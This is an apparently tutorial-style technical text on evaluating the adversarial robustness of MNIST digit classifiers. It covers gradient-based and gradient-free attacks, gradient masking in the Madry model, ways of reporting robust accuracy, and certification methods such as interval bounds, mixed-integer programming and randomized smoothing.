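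Each run of PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, which may differ depending on the random starting point. With restarts, the attacker runs PGD from several random points and succeeds if any run changes the label. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, but their losses were nearly equal. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find much higher maxima than PGD.

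Restarting an attack helps because runs that reach nearly equal losses can end on different sides of a decision boundary. "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that lengthening a single run from 40 steps to 100 lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%, while twenty restarts of 40 steps lowered it to 90.4%. The restarts took 800 gradient computations per image, compared with 100 for the longer run.

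The estimated robustness of the Madry model fell over four years on the public leaderboard that Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) kept for white-box attacks. All entries use the full test set and a budget of 0.3.

| Attack | Accuracy left | Date of entry |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | November 2017 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 92.52% | November 2017 |
| PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% | November 2017 |
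| Gradient attack towards the best-chosen wrong digit | 88.85% | May 2018 |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% | August 2018 |
| Square Attack | 88.25% | January 2020 |
| Guided Local Attack | 88.00% | August 2021 |

Of 10,000 test images, the classifier misclassified 364 under FGSM and 1,200 under the best attack, so an evaluator who stopped at FGSM would have missed over two thirds of the errors. Most of the drop in accuracy came from taking many steps and restarting. All later methods together lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points, which fits the conjecture about PGD. The Square Attack, which tries random square patches and uses no gradients, came within 0.25 points of the best entry. This result is independent support for the conjecture, though not proof.

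### L2: normalised gradients and minimum distance

PGD needs two alterations to work under L2. Tramèr and Boneh derive the step for every norm from one rule, which is to move in the direction $v$ that raises the loss fastest among all directions of length 1 in that norm. For a gradient $g$,

$$v = \arg\max_{\|v\|\le 1} v^{\top} g.$$

Under L-infinity, the solution is the sign of the gradient. Under L2, it is the gradient divided by its length, $g/\|g\|_2$, so pixels with larger gradients change more. The projection also differs under L2. If the length of the total change exceeds the budget, the attacker shrinks the change at every pixel by the same factor. For example, with a budget of 1.5, a total change of length 2 shrinks by a quarter at every pixel.

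Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget and searches for the nearest misclassified image. Write $Z_i$ for the network's raw score for digit $i$, before the network turns the scores into probabilities. The untargeted version of their objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(Z_y(x+\delta) - \max_{i\ne y} Z_i(x+\delta),\ -\kappa\Big).$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second is positive while the correct digit has the highest score, and it stops decreasing once a wrong digit leads by κ. When κ is 0, any misclassification is enough, while a larger κ requires a more confident one. The constant $c$ balances the two terms. If it is too small, the digit stays correctly classified, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary, so the attack runs a binary search for the smallest $c$ that works. To keep pixels between black and white, the attack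 writes each altered pixel as $(\tanh w + 1)/2$, which lies between 0 and 1 for any $w$, and optimises $w$. Croce and Hein used 40 rounds of binary search and 10,000 optimiser iterations.

DeepFool, an older and much faster attack, treats the classifier as linear around the current image. It computes where the nearest decision boundary would be under this approximation, moves the image there, and repeats until the label changes. It then stops, without moving the result back towards the original digit.

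Croce and Hein built their Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) to correct this. For each wrong digit $l$ the estimated distance to the boundary is

$$d_l = \frac{|Z_l - Z_y|}{\|\nabla Z_l - \nabla Z_y\|_q}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1,$$

where $p$ is the norm of the threat model, so that $q$ is 2 for L2 attacks and 1 for L-infinity attacks. One iteration has four steps:

1. Pick the wrong digit with the smallest $d_l$ and approximate its boundary by a flat plane.
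2. Find the point on the plane nearest to the current image and the point nearest to the original digit, keeping pixels between 0 and 1 in both cases.
3. Move to a blend of the two points, with a weight of at most 0.1 on the second in the MNIST experiments, and overshoot by 5%.
4. If the classifier now gives a wrong label, record the distance and move a tenth of the way back towards the original digit.

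The last step moves the attack along the boundary towards the original digit, so it finds successively closer adversarial examples. A short search along the line between the best example and the original digit then reduces the distance further. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all scores by a thousand does not affect the attack, because the factor cancels in $d_l$.

The Boundary Attack, by Brendel and colleagues, is a decision-based attack, meaning that it uses only the predicted label and needs no gradients or scores. It starts from an image that the classifier labels differently from the original digit, such as random noise. It then repeatedly makes a small random move at constant distance from the digit, followed by a small move towards it, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. Over thousands of queries, the image gets closer to the digit while staying near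 the decision boundary. A good gradient attack does slightly better on an ordinary network. At an L2 budget of 1.5, Schott and colleagues measured 13% accuracy under PGD and 21% under the Boundary Attack.

### L1 and L0: choosing which pixels to change

The steepest direction under L1 changes only the pixel with the largest gradient, so PGD would alter one pixel per step, which is very slow. Tramèr and Boneh replaced it with Sparse L1 Descent (SLIDE), which changes the few per cent of pixels with the largest gradients. It skips any pixel that is already fully black or white and that the step would push out of range, then projects the total change back to the L1 budget. Croce and Hein used a setting of 1% on MNIST, which changes about eight pixels per step. The elastic-net attack (EAD) adapts Carlini and Wagner's method to L1.

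Under L0, the attacker has a different problem, which is choosing which pixels to change. There are about 10²⁶ ways to choose 12 pixels out of 784. A computer that tested a billion choices per second would need about three billion years for one digit, even if it tried only one setting for the chosen pixels. Exhaustive search is practical for one pixel (784 choices) or two (306,936), but four pixels give 15.6 billion choices. Gradients are of limited help because they describe the effect of very small changes in pixel values, while an L0 attacker usually makes the largest change possible, such as turning a black pixel white.

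The saliency-map attack of Papernot and colleagues (2016) uses gradients anyway and picks pixels greedily, two at a time. For a target digit $t$ and a pair of pixels $p$ and $q$, it computes

$$a_{pq} = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}} \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_{pq} = \sum_{i\in\{p,q\}}\ \sum_{j\neq t} \frac{\partial Z_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

Brightening the pair raises the target's score if $a_{pq}$ is positive and lowers the other scores overall if $b_{pq}$ is negative. Among pairs that meet both conditions, the attack picks the one with the largest product $-a_{pq}b_{pq}$, turns both pixels fully white, and repeats until the label changes. It never reverses an earlier change, even if later ones have made it unnecessary. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack instead starts with an L2 attack that may alter every pixel. It then fixes the least-contributing pixel at its original value and repeats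 the L2 attack on the remaining pixels, continuing this way until the L2 attack fails.

Schott and colleagues introduced the Pointwise Attack, which needs only labels:

1. Turn random pixels fully black or fully white (salt-and-pepper noise) until the classifier gets the digit wrong.
2. Go through the altered pixels and restore each one to its original value if the label stays wrong without it.
3. Stop when no altered pixel can be restored.

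Every pixel in the final set is necessary, but a smaller set may exist. The search might end with nine pixels when four others would have been enough. Schott and colleagues therefore ran the attack ten times. Against the Madry model, the noise alone changed a median of 13.5 pixels, and the full attack changed a median of 4. When the full attack could change up to 12 pixels, the model misclassified every digit.

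Two later methods search more systematically. Sparse-RS, a random-search attack from 2020, fixes the number of pixels in advance. It holds a set of that size, swaps a few members for random others at each step, gives the new ones random extreme values, and keeps the swap if the correct digit's lead over the next-best one shrinks. It needs the scores but no gradients. Sigma-zero, from 2024, makes the pixel count smooth enough for gradient descent by replacing it with

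$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}.$$

With σ = 0.001, a pixel changed by 0.5 adds 0.996 to the sum and one changed by 0.01 adds 0.09, so the total is close to the number of clearly altered pixels. After each step, sigma-zero resets the smallest changes to zero. Since sigma-zero depends on gradients and Sparse-RS does not, it makes sense to run both on any network whose gradients may be unreliable.

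### Gradient masking in the Madry model

The Madry model's gradients are unreliable for every norm except the one used in training. Schott and colleagues ran ten L2 attacks against the model. The table gives the median adversarial distance and the accuracy at a budget of 1.5 for seven of them and for all ten combined.

| L2 attack on the Madry model | Uses | Median distance | Accuracy at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
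| Gaussian noise | labels | 5.4 | 96% |
| Transfer from another network | the other network's gradients | 3.7 | 94% |
| DeepFool | gradients | 9.0 | 91% |
| L2 BIM | gradients | 4.8 | 88% |
| L2 BIM with estimated gradients | scores | 3.4 | 88% |
| Pointwise Attack | labels | 1.9 | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | labels | 1.4 | 37% |
| All ten combined | | 1.4 | 35% |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is an older name for what is essentially PGD. It left accuracy at 88%, while the Boundary Attack reduced it to 37%. Even the Pointwise Attack, which is designed to change few pixels and does not take L2 distance into account, was more effective than every gradient-based attack.

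A white-box attacker can always ignore the weights and run a label-only search, so gradient-based attacks should do at least as well as attacks that don't use gradients. When they do worse, the usual cause is gradient masking, in which the gradients give the attack a wrong direction or no direction at all.

The cause here lies in the first layer. Mądry and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network used only 3 of its 32 first-layer filters, and that each of the three had only one non-zero weight. Such a filter looks at one pixel at a time and applies a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh give the three filters of the released network as approximately

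$$\mathrm{ReLU}(0.6\,(x-0.3)),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(1.34\,(x-0.3)),\qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(0.86\,(x-0.7)),$$

where ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. (The other filters have very small weights and contribute little.)

Under an L-infinity budget of 0.3, a black pixel can rise to 0.3 at most, and all three filters still return 0. A white pixel can fall to 0.7, which lowers the second filter's output from 0.94 to 0.54 but leaves it above 0. Apart from the few grey pixels, the attacker can't push any pixel across the threshold at 0.3. The loss is therefore smooth and rather flat within the budget, and the gradients PGD uses accurately reflect how little the attacker can raise it.

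An L2 attacker can push a pixel well past 0.3, which switches on two filters at once, but the pixel's gradient is almost zero until it reaches that threshold. A budget of 1.5 could lift 24 black pixels just over the threshold, but the attacker cannot use the gradient to choose them. If the attacker spreads the budget evenly over the roughly 640 black pixels, each rises by 0.06, a fifth of the way to the threshold, and the filters' outputs do not change at all. The thresholds therefore make the L2 attack similar to the L0 problem, where the hard part is choosing the pixels.

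Tramèr and Boneh checked this explanation on a network that they had trained in the same way, plotting its loss along the direction PGD had taken and the direction a gradient-free attack had taken. The loss was flat and then rose suddenly, like a staircase, and the successful direction was at right angles to PGD's. Li and colleagues (2018) had instead proposed that adversarial training makes all gradients much smaller. Tramèr and Boneh object that small gradients would also have hampered L-infinity attacks, which work well. Results on their own network support this objection. At an L-infinity budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 91.1% under PGD and 98.5% under a label-only attack. At an L2 budget of 2, its accuracy was 78.1% under PGD, 78.4% under Carlini and Wagner's attack and 14.0% under the gradient-free Boundary Attack. The gradient-free attack was also stronger under L1, where accuracy at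 a budget of 10 was 66.9% under SLIDE and 15.0% under the Pointwise Attack.

Estimating the gradients numerically does not help, as the two BIM rows in the table show. If an attacker changes a black pixel slightly, the input stays on the same flat step of the function, so the scores do not change. This is true whether or not the attacker knows the weights.

But the thresholds alone do not explain the network's L-infinity robustness. When Mądry and colleagues manually added the features they had observed to a network and trained it without adversarial examples, PGD fooled it on every test image.

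Masking led Mądry and colleagues to overestimate their network's L2 robustness. They plotted its accuracy under L2 PGD and reported that it remained quite good at a budget of 4.5, where the changes were large enough to confuse people. According to Schott and colleagues, that curve puts the median distance above 5, but they measured 1.4 using the Boundary Attack.

Even that figure was too generous. Croce and Hein later attacked both the Madry model and an undefended network with the same architecture, using the first 500 test images. These are the accuracies at an L2 budget of 1.5, with 100 restarts for PGD and FAB:

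| Network | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner | PGD | Linear Region Attack | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 19.8% | 8.8% | 8.2% | 7.8% | 7.0% |
| Madry model | 93.0% | 77.6% | 77.0% | 25.8% | 12.2% |

On the undefended network, four of the five attacks give results within two points of each other, so an evaluator could use any of those four. On the Madry model, results differ by as much as 81 points depending on the attack. FAB left no image correctly classified at a budget of 2.5, far below the 4.5 at which the original plot still showed good accuracy. Under L1 at a budget of 10, accuracy was 70.3% against PGD with SLIDE's steps, 27.4% against EAD and 2.4% against FAB.

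FAB also uses gradients, but Croce and Hein attribute its success to using only the gradient's direction, not its size. The length of its jumps probably helps too. Where the gradient is tiny, the linear estimate places the boundary far away, and a long jump can carry pixels past the threshold into the region where the filters respond. DeepFool makes similar jumps, but its successful adversarial examples were 4.95 away from the original digits on average, while FAB moved back toward the originals and reached an average of 1.12.

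Gradient masking can also come from rounding error. Croce and Hein describe a network for small colour photographs that kept 90.2% accuracy under PGD. When they divided all its scores by a million, which changes no prediction, accuracy under the same attack fell to 12.9%. A larger step size lowered it to 2.5%, and FAB lowered accuracy to 0.3% on the original network. The original scores were so large that the network gave almost all the probability to one class for every image. The gradient of the usual loss was then too small for the computer to represent, so it was rounded to zero and PGD could not change the image.

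### Checks for an evaluation

The Madry results suggest running at least one gradient-free attack under every norm in an evaluation. Suitable choices are the Square Attack for L-infinity, the Boundary Attack for L2, the Pointwise Attack for L1, and the Pointwise Attack or Sparse-RS for L0. These supplement gradient attacks but can't replace them, because a label-only search is often weaker when the gradients are reliable. If the gradient-free attack is much more effective, the gradient results are weak evidence of that network's robustness under that norm.

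Restarts matter most where the loss is rough. On the Madry model at an L2 budget of 1.5, Croce and Hein found 47.0% accuracy with one run of FAB, 20.6% with ten and 12.2% with a hundred. The estimate can stop falling as restarts are added and still be too high. At a budget of 1, a hundred runs of PGD lowered the accuracy only from 92.2% to 89.8%, which looks like convergence, but FAB lowered it to 65.4%.

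Testing with an unlimited budget reveals broken attacks. Every classifier must fail once the budget is large enough to replace the digit with any other image, because the attacker can submit an image that the classifier assigns to a different digit. That budget is 1 under L-infinity, 28 under L2 and 784 under L0 and L1. Accuracy should be near chance well before that, at 0.5 under L-infinity and 14 under L2, because those budgets let the attacker turn any digit into a uniform grey square. Some attacks on the Madry model fail this test. Schott and colleagues list an infinite median distance for the L2 version of FGSM, meaning the attack found no adversarial example of any size for at least half of the digits.

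Standard attacks may not suit an unusual classifier. ABS, the classifier built by Schott and colleagues, runs a search for every image it labels, so it has no usable gradient. They wrote an attack that exploits its structure. The attack finds the wrong digit that best explains the image under the model, generates the model's version of that digit, and blends 1% of it into the image, repeating until the label changes. Two binary searches then shrink the change. At an L2 budget of 1.5, this attack left 85% accuracy and the Boundary Attack left 83%, so the tailored attack was slightly weaker. It was still worth running, because nobody could have known beforehand which would be stronger. Outsiders may also find a weakness that the designers missed, and Schott and colleagues said they would release the trained model so that others could attack it.

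An evaluator should combine attacks image by image and count a digit as robust only if every attack failed on it. The score from the best single attack can overstate robustness, because different attacks succeed on different digits. Tramèr and Boneh ran three L1 attacks on a network trained against several norms. The network's accuracy was 66.3%, 62.4% and 68.6% under the individual attacks, and 53.9% when they were combined.

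Recent guidance builds the whole evaluation around this per-image minimum. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, recommend a pool of minimum-distance attacks for each of L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity. For every image they keep the smallest change that any attack in the pool has found,

$$d(x) = \min_{a\in\mathcal{A}} d_a(x),$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the pool and $d_a(x)$ the distance that attack $a$ found. They call the resulting estimate of robustness the attack frontier. They contrast this with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that has become the standard test for photograph classifiers. AutoAttack runs at one budget, and its result gives no indication of how much further a stronger attack could have gone.

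Running a full pool of attacks on every image takes many passes through the network, so Scionis and colleagues also choose a subset that needs fewer. They start with no attacks and repeatedly assign more passes to the attack that brings the estimate closest to the frontier per extra pass. Some attacks get only 100 or 200 passes because they rarely improve after that. Under L2, a subset with 4,000 passes matched or beat AutoAttack, which used up to 7,566, on 12 of 13 classifiers of photographs.

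Minimum-distance attacks can be fast on MNIST as well. For 1,000 digits and five L2 budgets, Croce and Hein report that FAB took 1,613 seconds with 100 restarts. PGD, which has to run again for each budget, took 3,825 seconds with the same number of restarts. However, PGD was the stronger attack against the Madry model at an L-infinity budget of 0.325, where it reduced accuracy to 64.7%, compared with 81.3% for FAB.

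A frontier's reliability depends on the attacks in its pool. Minimum-distance attacks typically rely on gradients, as Scionis and colleagues note, so several of them can fail on the same network for the same reason. With only DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack in the pool, the Madry model would have appeared to have more than 70% accuracy at an L2 budget of 1.5, and the two attacks' agreement on most images would have seemed to confirm that figure.

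## Reporting robust accuracy and proving lower bounds

Running a pool of attacks yields one number for each test digit, the size of the smallest change found that made the classifier wrong. A published score condenses thousands of these numbers into one or two, and the choice of summary can determine which classifier looks better. Attack results are only upper bounds on robustness. Lower bounds come from proofs, which can also determine the exact value for small networks.

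### Three summaries of the same distances

Schott and colleagues assign a distance of 0 to a digit that the classifier gets wrong without any change, and a distance of infinity to a digit on which every attack failed. Robust accuracy at a given budget, as measured by these attacks, is then the share of digits whose distance is larger than the budget.

Papers usually report robust accuracy at one perturbation budget. They can also report the median adversarial distance, which is the budget at which accuracy falls to 50%, or plot accuracy against all budgets as an accuracy-distortion curve. The first two measures are each a single point on this curve.

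The median needs no choice of budget, and it copes with failed attacks. One infinite distance makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the attacks succeed on more than half the digits. If all distances $d_i$ are finite, their mean is the area under the curve:

$$\int_0^\infty \text{RA}(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i.$$

Two of the classifiers that Schott and colleagues attacked under L-infinity change places depending on the measure:

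| Classifier | No attack | Accuracy at 0.3 | Median distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madry model | 98.8% | 88% | 0.34 |
| Binary ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 0.44 |

At a budget of 0.3, the Madry model leads by 11 points. Its accuracy then falls steeply to 50% at 0.34, while Binary ABS doesn't fall to 50% until 0.44, so Binary ABS is ahead at 0.35.

Schott and colleagues call the Madry model's lead at 0.3 an artefact of the threshold. That is fair if 0.3 is just a customary number, but against an attacker who could not exceed 0.3, the Madry model would be the better choice. Only the full curve lets readers compare the models at the limit that fits the attacker they have in mind.

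Comparing medians can also mislead about accuracy at a fixed budget. Under L2, the Madry model has a slightly larger median than Binary ABS (1.4 against 1.3) but lower accuracy at a budget of 1.5 (35% against 39%). Under L0, Binary ABS and plain ABS have similar accuracy at twelve pixels (82% and 78%), although their medians are 36 and 22 pixels.

### Combining attacks image by image

Keeping the smallest distance for each digit can matter a lot, as an invented example shows. Two L2 attacks are run on seven digits, and the classifier already gets the first digit wrong.

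| Digit | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | ∞ | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Accuracy at 1.5 | 57% | 57% | 29% |
| Median | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

At a budget of 1.5, each attack leaves four of the seven digits correctly classified, so an evaluator who uses only the better attack's result would report a robust accuracy of 57%. But the two attacks succeed on different sets of digits, and only digits 6 and 7 are classified correctly under both. The true robust accuracy on these seven digits is therefore at most 29%.

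The effect on real classifiers is usually smaller. ABS had 13% accuracy at 0.3 under the strongest single L-infinity attack, and 8% under all the attacks together.

### Sampling error and training runs

Test digits are a sample, so a score measured on them has a margin of error. If a share $p$ of $N$ randomly chosen digits withstands the attacks, the 95% interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

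The interval is 3 points either way for a robust accuracy of 58% on 1,000 digits, and 0.6 points either way for 88% on all 10,000 test digits. It covers only the sampling error from the choice of digits. It does not cover the error from a weak attack, which can overstate robust accuracy by fifty points however many digits are tested.

Two classifiers tested on the same digits can be compared more precisely than these intervals suggest, because they tend to fail on the same digits. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a benchmark of training methods that make networks easier to certify, reports how many test digits had a failed proof at an L-infinity budget of 0.3. There were 771 for a five-layer network and 620 for a seven-layer one. The two networks shared 526 of these failures, compared with about 48 if the failures were independent. The networks differ by 1.5 percentage points, and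 accounting for the overlap reduces the margin of error on that difference from about 0.7 points to under 0.4. This calculation requires results for individual digits, which is a good reason to publish them.

Networks with the same architecture and training method still differ if their random seeds differ, and using more test digits cannot reduce this variation. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares it with the gains claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness. The largest gain was 9.85 points, and the standard deviation between seeds among the study's MNIST networks was larger than that. Networks that did well on one set of digits also did well on another (the correlation was 98.9%), so the variation comes from the networks rather than the test sample. Mao and colleagues found far less variation, with standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.21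 points over three seeds at a budget of 0.3. The variation evidently depends on how the networks are built and trained, so researchers have to measure it for each method.

### Interval bounds for L-infinity

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to prove robustness under L-infinity. The budget confines each pixel to an interval, and IBP works forward through the network, computing an interval for the output of every neuron.

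Take a neuron that computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 - 0.5)$ from two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.2, and a budget of 0.1. The first pixel can lie anywhere from 0.8 to 1.0 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The output is lowest when the first pixel is as dark as possible and the second as bright as possible:

$$2(0.8) - 0.3 - 0.5 = 0.8.$$

It is highest in the opposite case:

$$2(1.0) - 0.1 - 0.5 = 1.4.$$

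So $h$ lies between 0.8 and 1.4, and for this one neuron the bounds are exact.

The trouble starts when several later values depend on the same neuron. Suppose the network's score for a 3 is $h$ and its score for an 8 is $0.9h$. The 3 always wins, because $h$ is positive. IBP, however, computes the two scores separately and gets 0.8 to 1.4 for the 3 and 0.72 to 1.26 for the 8. To prove that the 3 wins, it compares the lowest possible score for the 3 with the highest possible score for the 8:

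$$0.8 - 1.26 = -0.46.$$

The result is negative, so the proof fails on a digit that no attack can break. This happens because the calculation allows $h$ to be 0.8 in one score and 1.4 in the other. Mao and colleagues note that errors of this kind grow exponentially with network depth.

Verifiers that use more computation avoid part of the error by tracking how each neuron depends on the pixels, usually with linear upper and lower bounds. They still fail to certify some robust digits, and which ones they miss depends on the network. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026), a verifier based on linear programming certified 42% of digits for one MNIST network at a budget of 0.1, and 88% for another network with the same architecture whose training method was also based on linear programming. Low certified accuracy may therefore mean that the network is fragile or only that the verifier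 doesn't suit it.

Running a second verifier and an attack helps to tell these cases apart. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) makes this comparison on 300 MNIST digits at a budget of 0.2. For a network trained with IBP, one verifier certified 245 digits and another 250, while 258 withstood PGD, so the better verifier left only eight digits undecided. If any network's certified accuracy exceeds its accuracy under attack on the same digits, one of the programs has a bug.

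### Exact answers by mixed-integer programming

In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) found the exact robust accuracy of several small MNIST networks. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. It can describe a ReLU network exactly because a ReLU is linear on each side of zero.

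Let $x$ be the input to a ReLU, $y$ its output, and $l$ and $u$ the bounds on $x$ that a method such as IBP provides. If $l$ is at least 0, then $y = x$, as in the neuron above. If $u$ is at most 0, then $y = 0$. Only when the interval contains zero in its interior does the program need a variable $a$, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off:

$$y \ge x,\quad y \ge 0,\quad y \le x - l(1-a),\quad y \le u\,a,\quad a\in\{0,1\}.$$

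The constraints force $y = x$ when $a = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $a = 0$. A solver then looks for a permitted image on which a wrong digit has the highest score. It either finds one, which is an adversarial example, or proves that none exists.

Each undecided ReLU in principle doubles the number of cases, so tight bounds are important. One network has 4,804 ReLUs, but at a budget of 0.1 an average of only about 121 were undecided per digit. The solver could also usually rule out most wrong digits in advance, and for more than half of the test digits it did not have to split into cases.

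The table converts the published errors into accuracies for this architecture, which has two convolutional layers. Each row describes a separate network trained against changes of the size shown in that row.

| L-infinity budget | Earlier proof method | Exact | After PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.18% | 95.62% | 95.89% |
| 0.2 | 82.50% | 89.32% | 90.46% |
| 0.3 | 64.97% | 74.21% | 77.30% |
| 0.4 | 37.51% | 51.02% | 60.78% |

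At a budget of 0.3, PGD failed to find existing adversarial examples for 309 of the 10,000 digits, and the earlier proofs failed on 924 digits that were robust. Both errors grow with the budget. Most of the digits PGD missed had their nearest adversarial example just inside the budget. These networks showed no sign of the gradient masking that makes L2 attacks on the Madry model unreliable, so the 0.3 row gives some idea of how much a competent L-infinity attack can overestimate robust accuracy.

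Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors. This was feasible because training had kept the networks' bounds tight. For a network with the same architecture but ordinary adversarial training, about 546 ReLUs were undecided at 0.1, the average time per digit rose from 3.5 to 136 seconds, and 3% of digits were still unsettled after 20 minutes each.

### Networks trained to be provable

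Most progress since then has come from changing the networks. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst image that an attack finds, which underestimates the true worst-case loss. IBP gives an overestimate. Several recent training methods minimise a mixture of the two,

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the balance. The first term keeps the network accurate and the second keeps its intervals narrow enough for a verifier. Oddly, tighter bounds than IBP's tend to produce worse networks. Researchers attribute this to the shape of the loss, which becomes less smooth and so harder to minimise.

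*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that its method, AD-CERT, has the highest certified accuracies in its comparison of methods for MNIST. AD-CERT uses an adversarially trained network as a teacher. A second network is trained to give the same probabilities on attacked digits as the teacher gives on the originals, while an IBP term keeps the second network's bounds narrow. The next-best method is TAPS, which uses IBP for the first part of a network and PGD for the rest, so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel.

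| Training | Certified at 0.1 | Under attack at 0.1 | Certified at 0.3 | Under attack at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD only | about 0% | 98.97% | about 0% | 93.83% |
| IBP | 98.26% | 98.27% | 93.80% | 94.30% |
| TAPS | 98.52% | 98.58% | 93.95% | 94.66% |
| AD-CERT | 98.53% | 98.55% | 93.98% | 94.64% |

(The first three rows are from Mao and colleagues, who used a different verifier and different attacks for some networks.)

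For AD-CERT at 0.1, two of the 10,000 digits survive the attack but are not proven robust, so the network's robust accuracy is known almost exactly. At 0.3 there are 66 such digits. AD-CERT beats TAPS by one digit at 0.1 and three at 0.3. Between seeds, TAPS varied by a standard deviation of 0.11 points at 0.3, or 11 digits, so this lead is no evidence that AD-CERT is better. Melis and colleagues describe the existing results on MNIST as saturated.

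The "about 0%" for adversarial training is a rough estimate. Mao and colleagues gave the verifier 1,000 seconds per digit and stopped after it had certified none of the first ten, which is compatible with a true certification rate of up to about 26%. The failures also don't mean that the network is fragile, since 93.83% of digits withstood a strong attack at 0.3.

A benchmark published in 2023 reported a best certified accuracy of 89% at radius 0.3, so the rise to 94% is recent. The guarantee at 0.3 still covers some altered digits that people would label differently, so the figure for radius 0.1 is easier to interpret.

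Rounding errors or bugs in the program that issues a certificate can also make the proof invalid. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier whose code has a machine-checked proof of correctness. On MNIST, its certified accuracy came within 0.3 points of the best result from unverified programs in the same setting.

### Randomized smoothing for L2

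The most common proof method under L2 is randomized smoothing, which builds a new classifier from an existing network. The new classifier adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each, and returns the digit with the most votes. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and altered images look nearly alike, so the vote cannot shift much.

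Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel and $p$ the probability that the network gives the winning digit on a noisy copy. The vote is then certain to stay the same for every L2 change smaller than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.99$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. To reach the customary budget of 1.5, $p$ must be at least 0.9987. With $\sigma = 1$, a $p$ of 0.933 is enough for the same radius, but such strong noise nearly buries the digit, so the network makes more mistakes. Goli and Farnia (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing*, identify this loss of visibility as the reason that plain Gaussian smoothing gives small radii on large images.

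Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates a lower bound on it from random samples. If all of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 95% lower bound on $p$ is 0.9997. With $\sigma = 0.5$, this limits the certified radius to about 1.72, however robust the classifier is. Each certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, unlike IBP's proofs. The classifier abstains when the vote is too close to pick a label confidently. *SPLITZ* (2024) gives the usual definition of certified accuracy for smoothing, which counts a digit only if the classifier does not abstain, the label is correct and the radius exceeds the budget.

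*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) lists certified L2 accuracies on MNIST for several smoothing methods, including three ways of training the underlying network:

| Training method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACER | 96% | 90% | 73% | 36% |
| SmoothMix | 98% | 93% | 82% | 45% |
| DRT | 98% | 93% | 83% | 48% |

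The paper's own method reaches 98% at a radius of 1.5, but that figure is not directly comparable because the method uses noise whose strength depends on the direction.

ABS kept 80% accuracy at a perturbation size of 1.5 under the attacks that Schott and colleagues tried, which is an upper bound on its robust accuracy. DRT's lower bound of 83% is higher, assuming the usual pixel scale. However, DRT's certificates apply to the vote and not to the underlying network, which may be easy to fool on a digit without added noise.

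### Randomized ablation for L0

Gaussian noise does not suit L0, where an attacker can change a pixel as far as the scale allows. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, hide pixels instead. Their classifier picks $k$ of the 784 pixels at random, marks all others as missing and asks a network for a label. It repeats this thousands of times and takes a vote. An attacker who changes $\rho$ pixels can affect only those votes in which at least one altered pixel is visible. The share of such votes is

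$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{784-\rho}{k}\Big/\binom{784}{k}.$$

With 45 visible pixels and 8 altered ones, 62% of the random selections contain no altered pixel, so $\Delta$ is 0.38. If a digit wins 90% of the votes, it keeps at least 52% after any change to 8 pixels, so it still wins. In general, a certificate requires $p - \Delta > 0.5$, where $p$ is again a lower bound estimated from samples.

The choice of $k$ involves a trade-off:

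| Visible pixels | Accuracy without attack | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.32% | none |
| 20 | 90.29% | 3 pixels |
| 45 | 96.72% | 8 pixels |
| 100 | 98.75% | 4 pixels |

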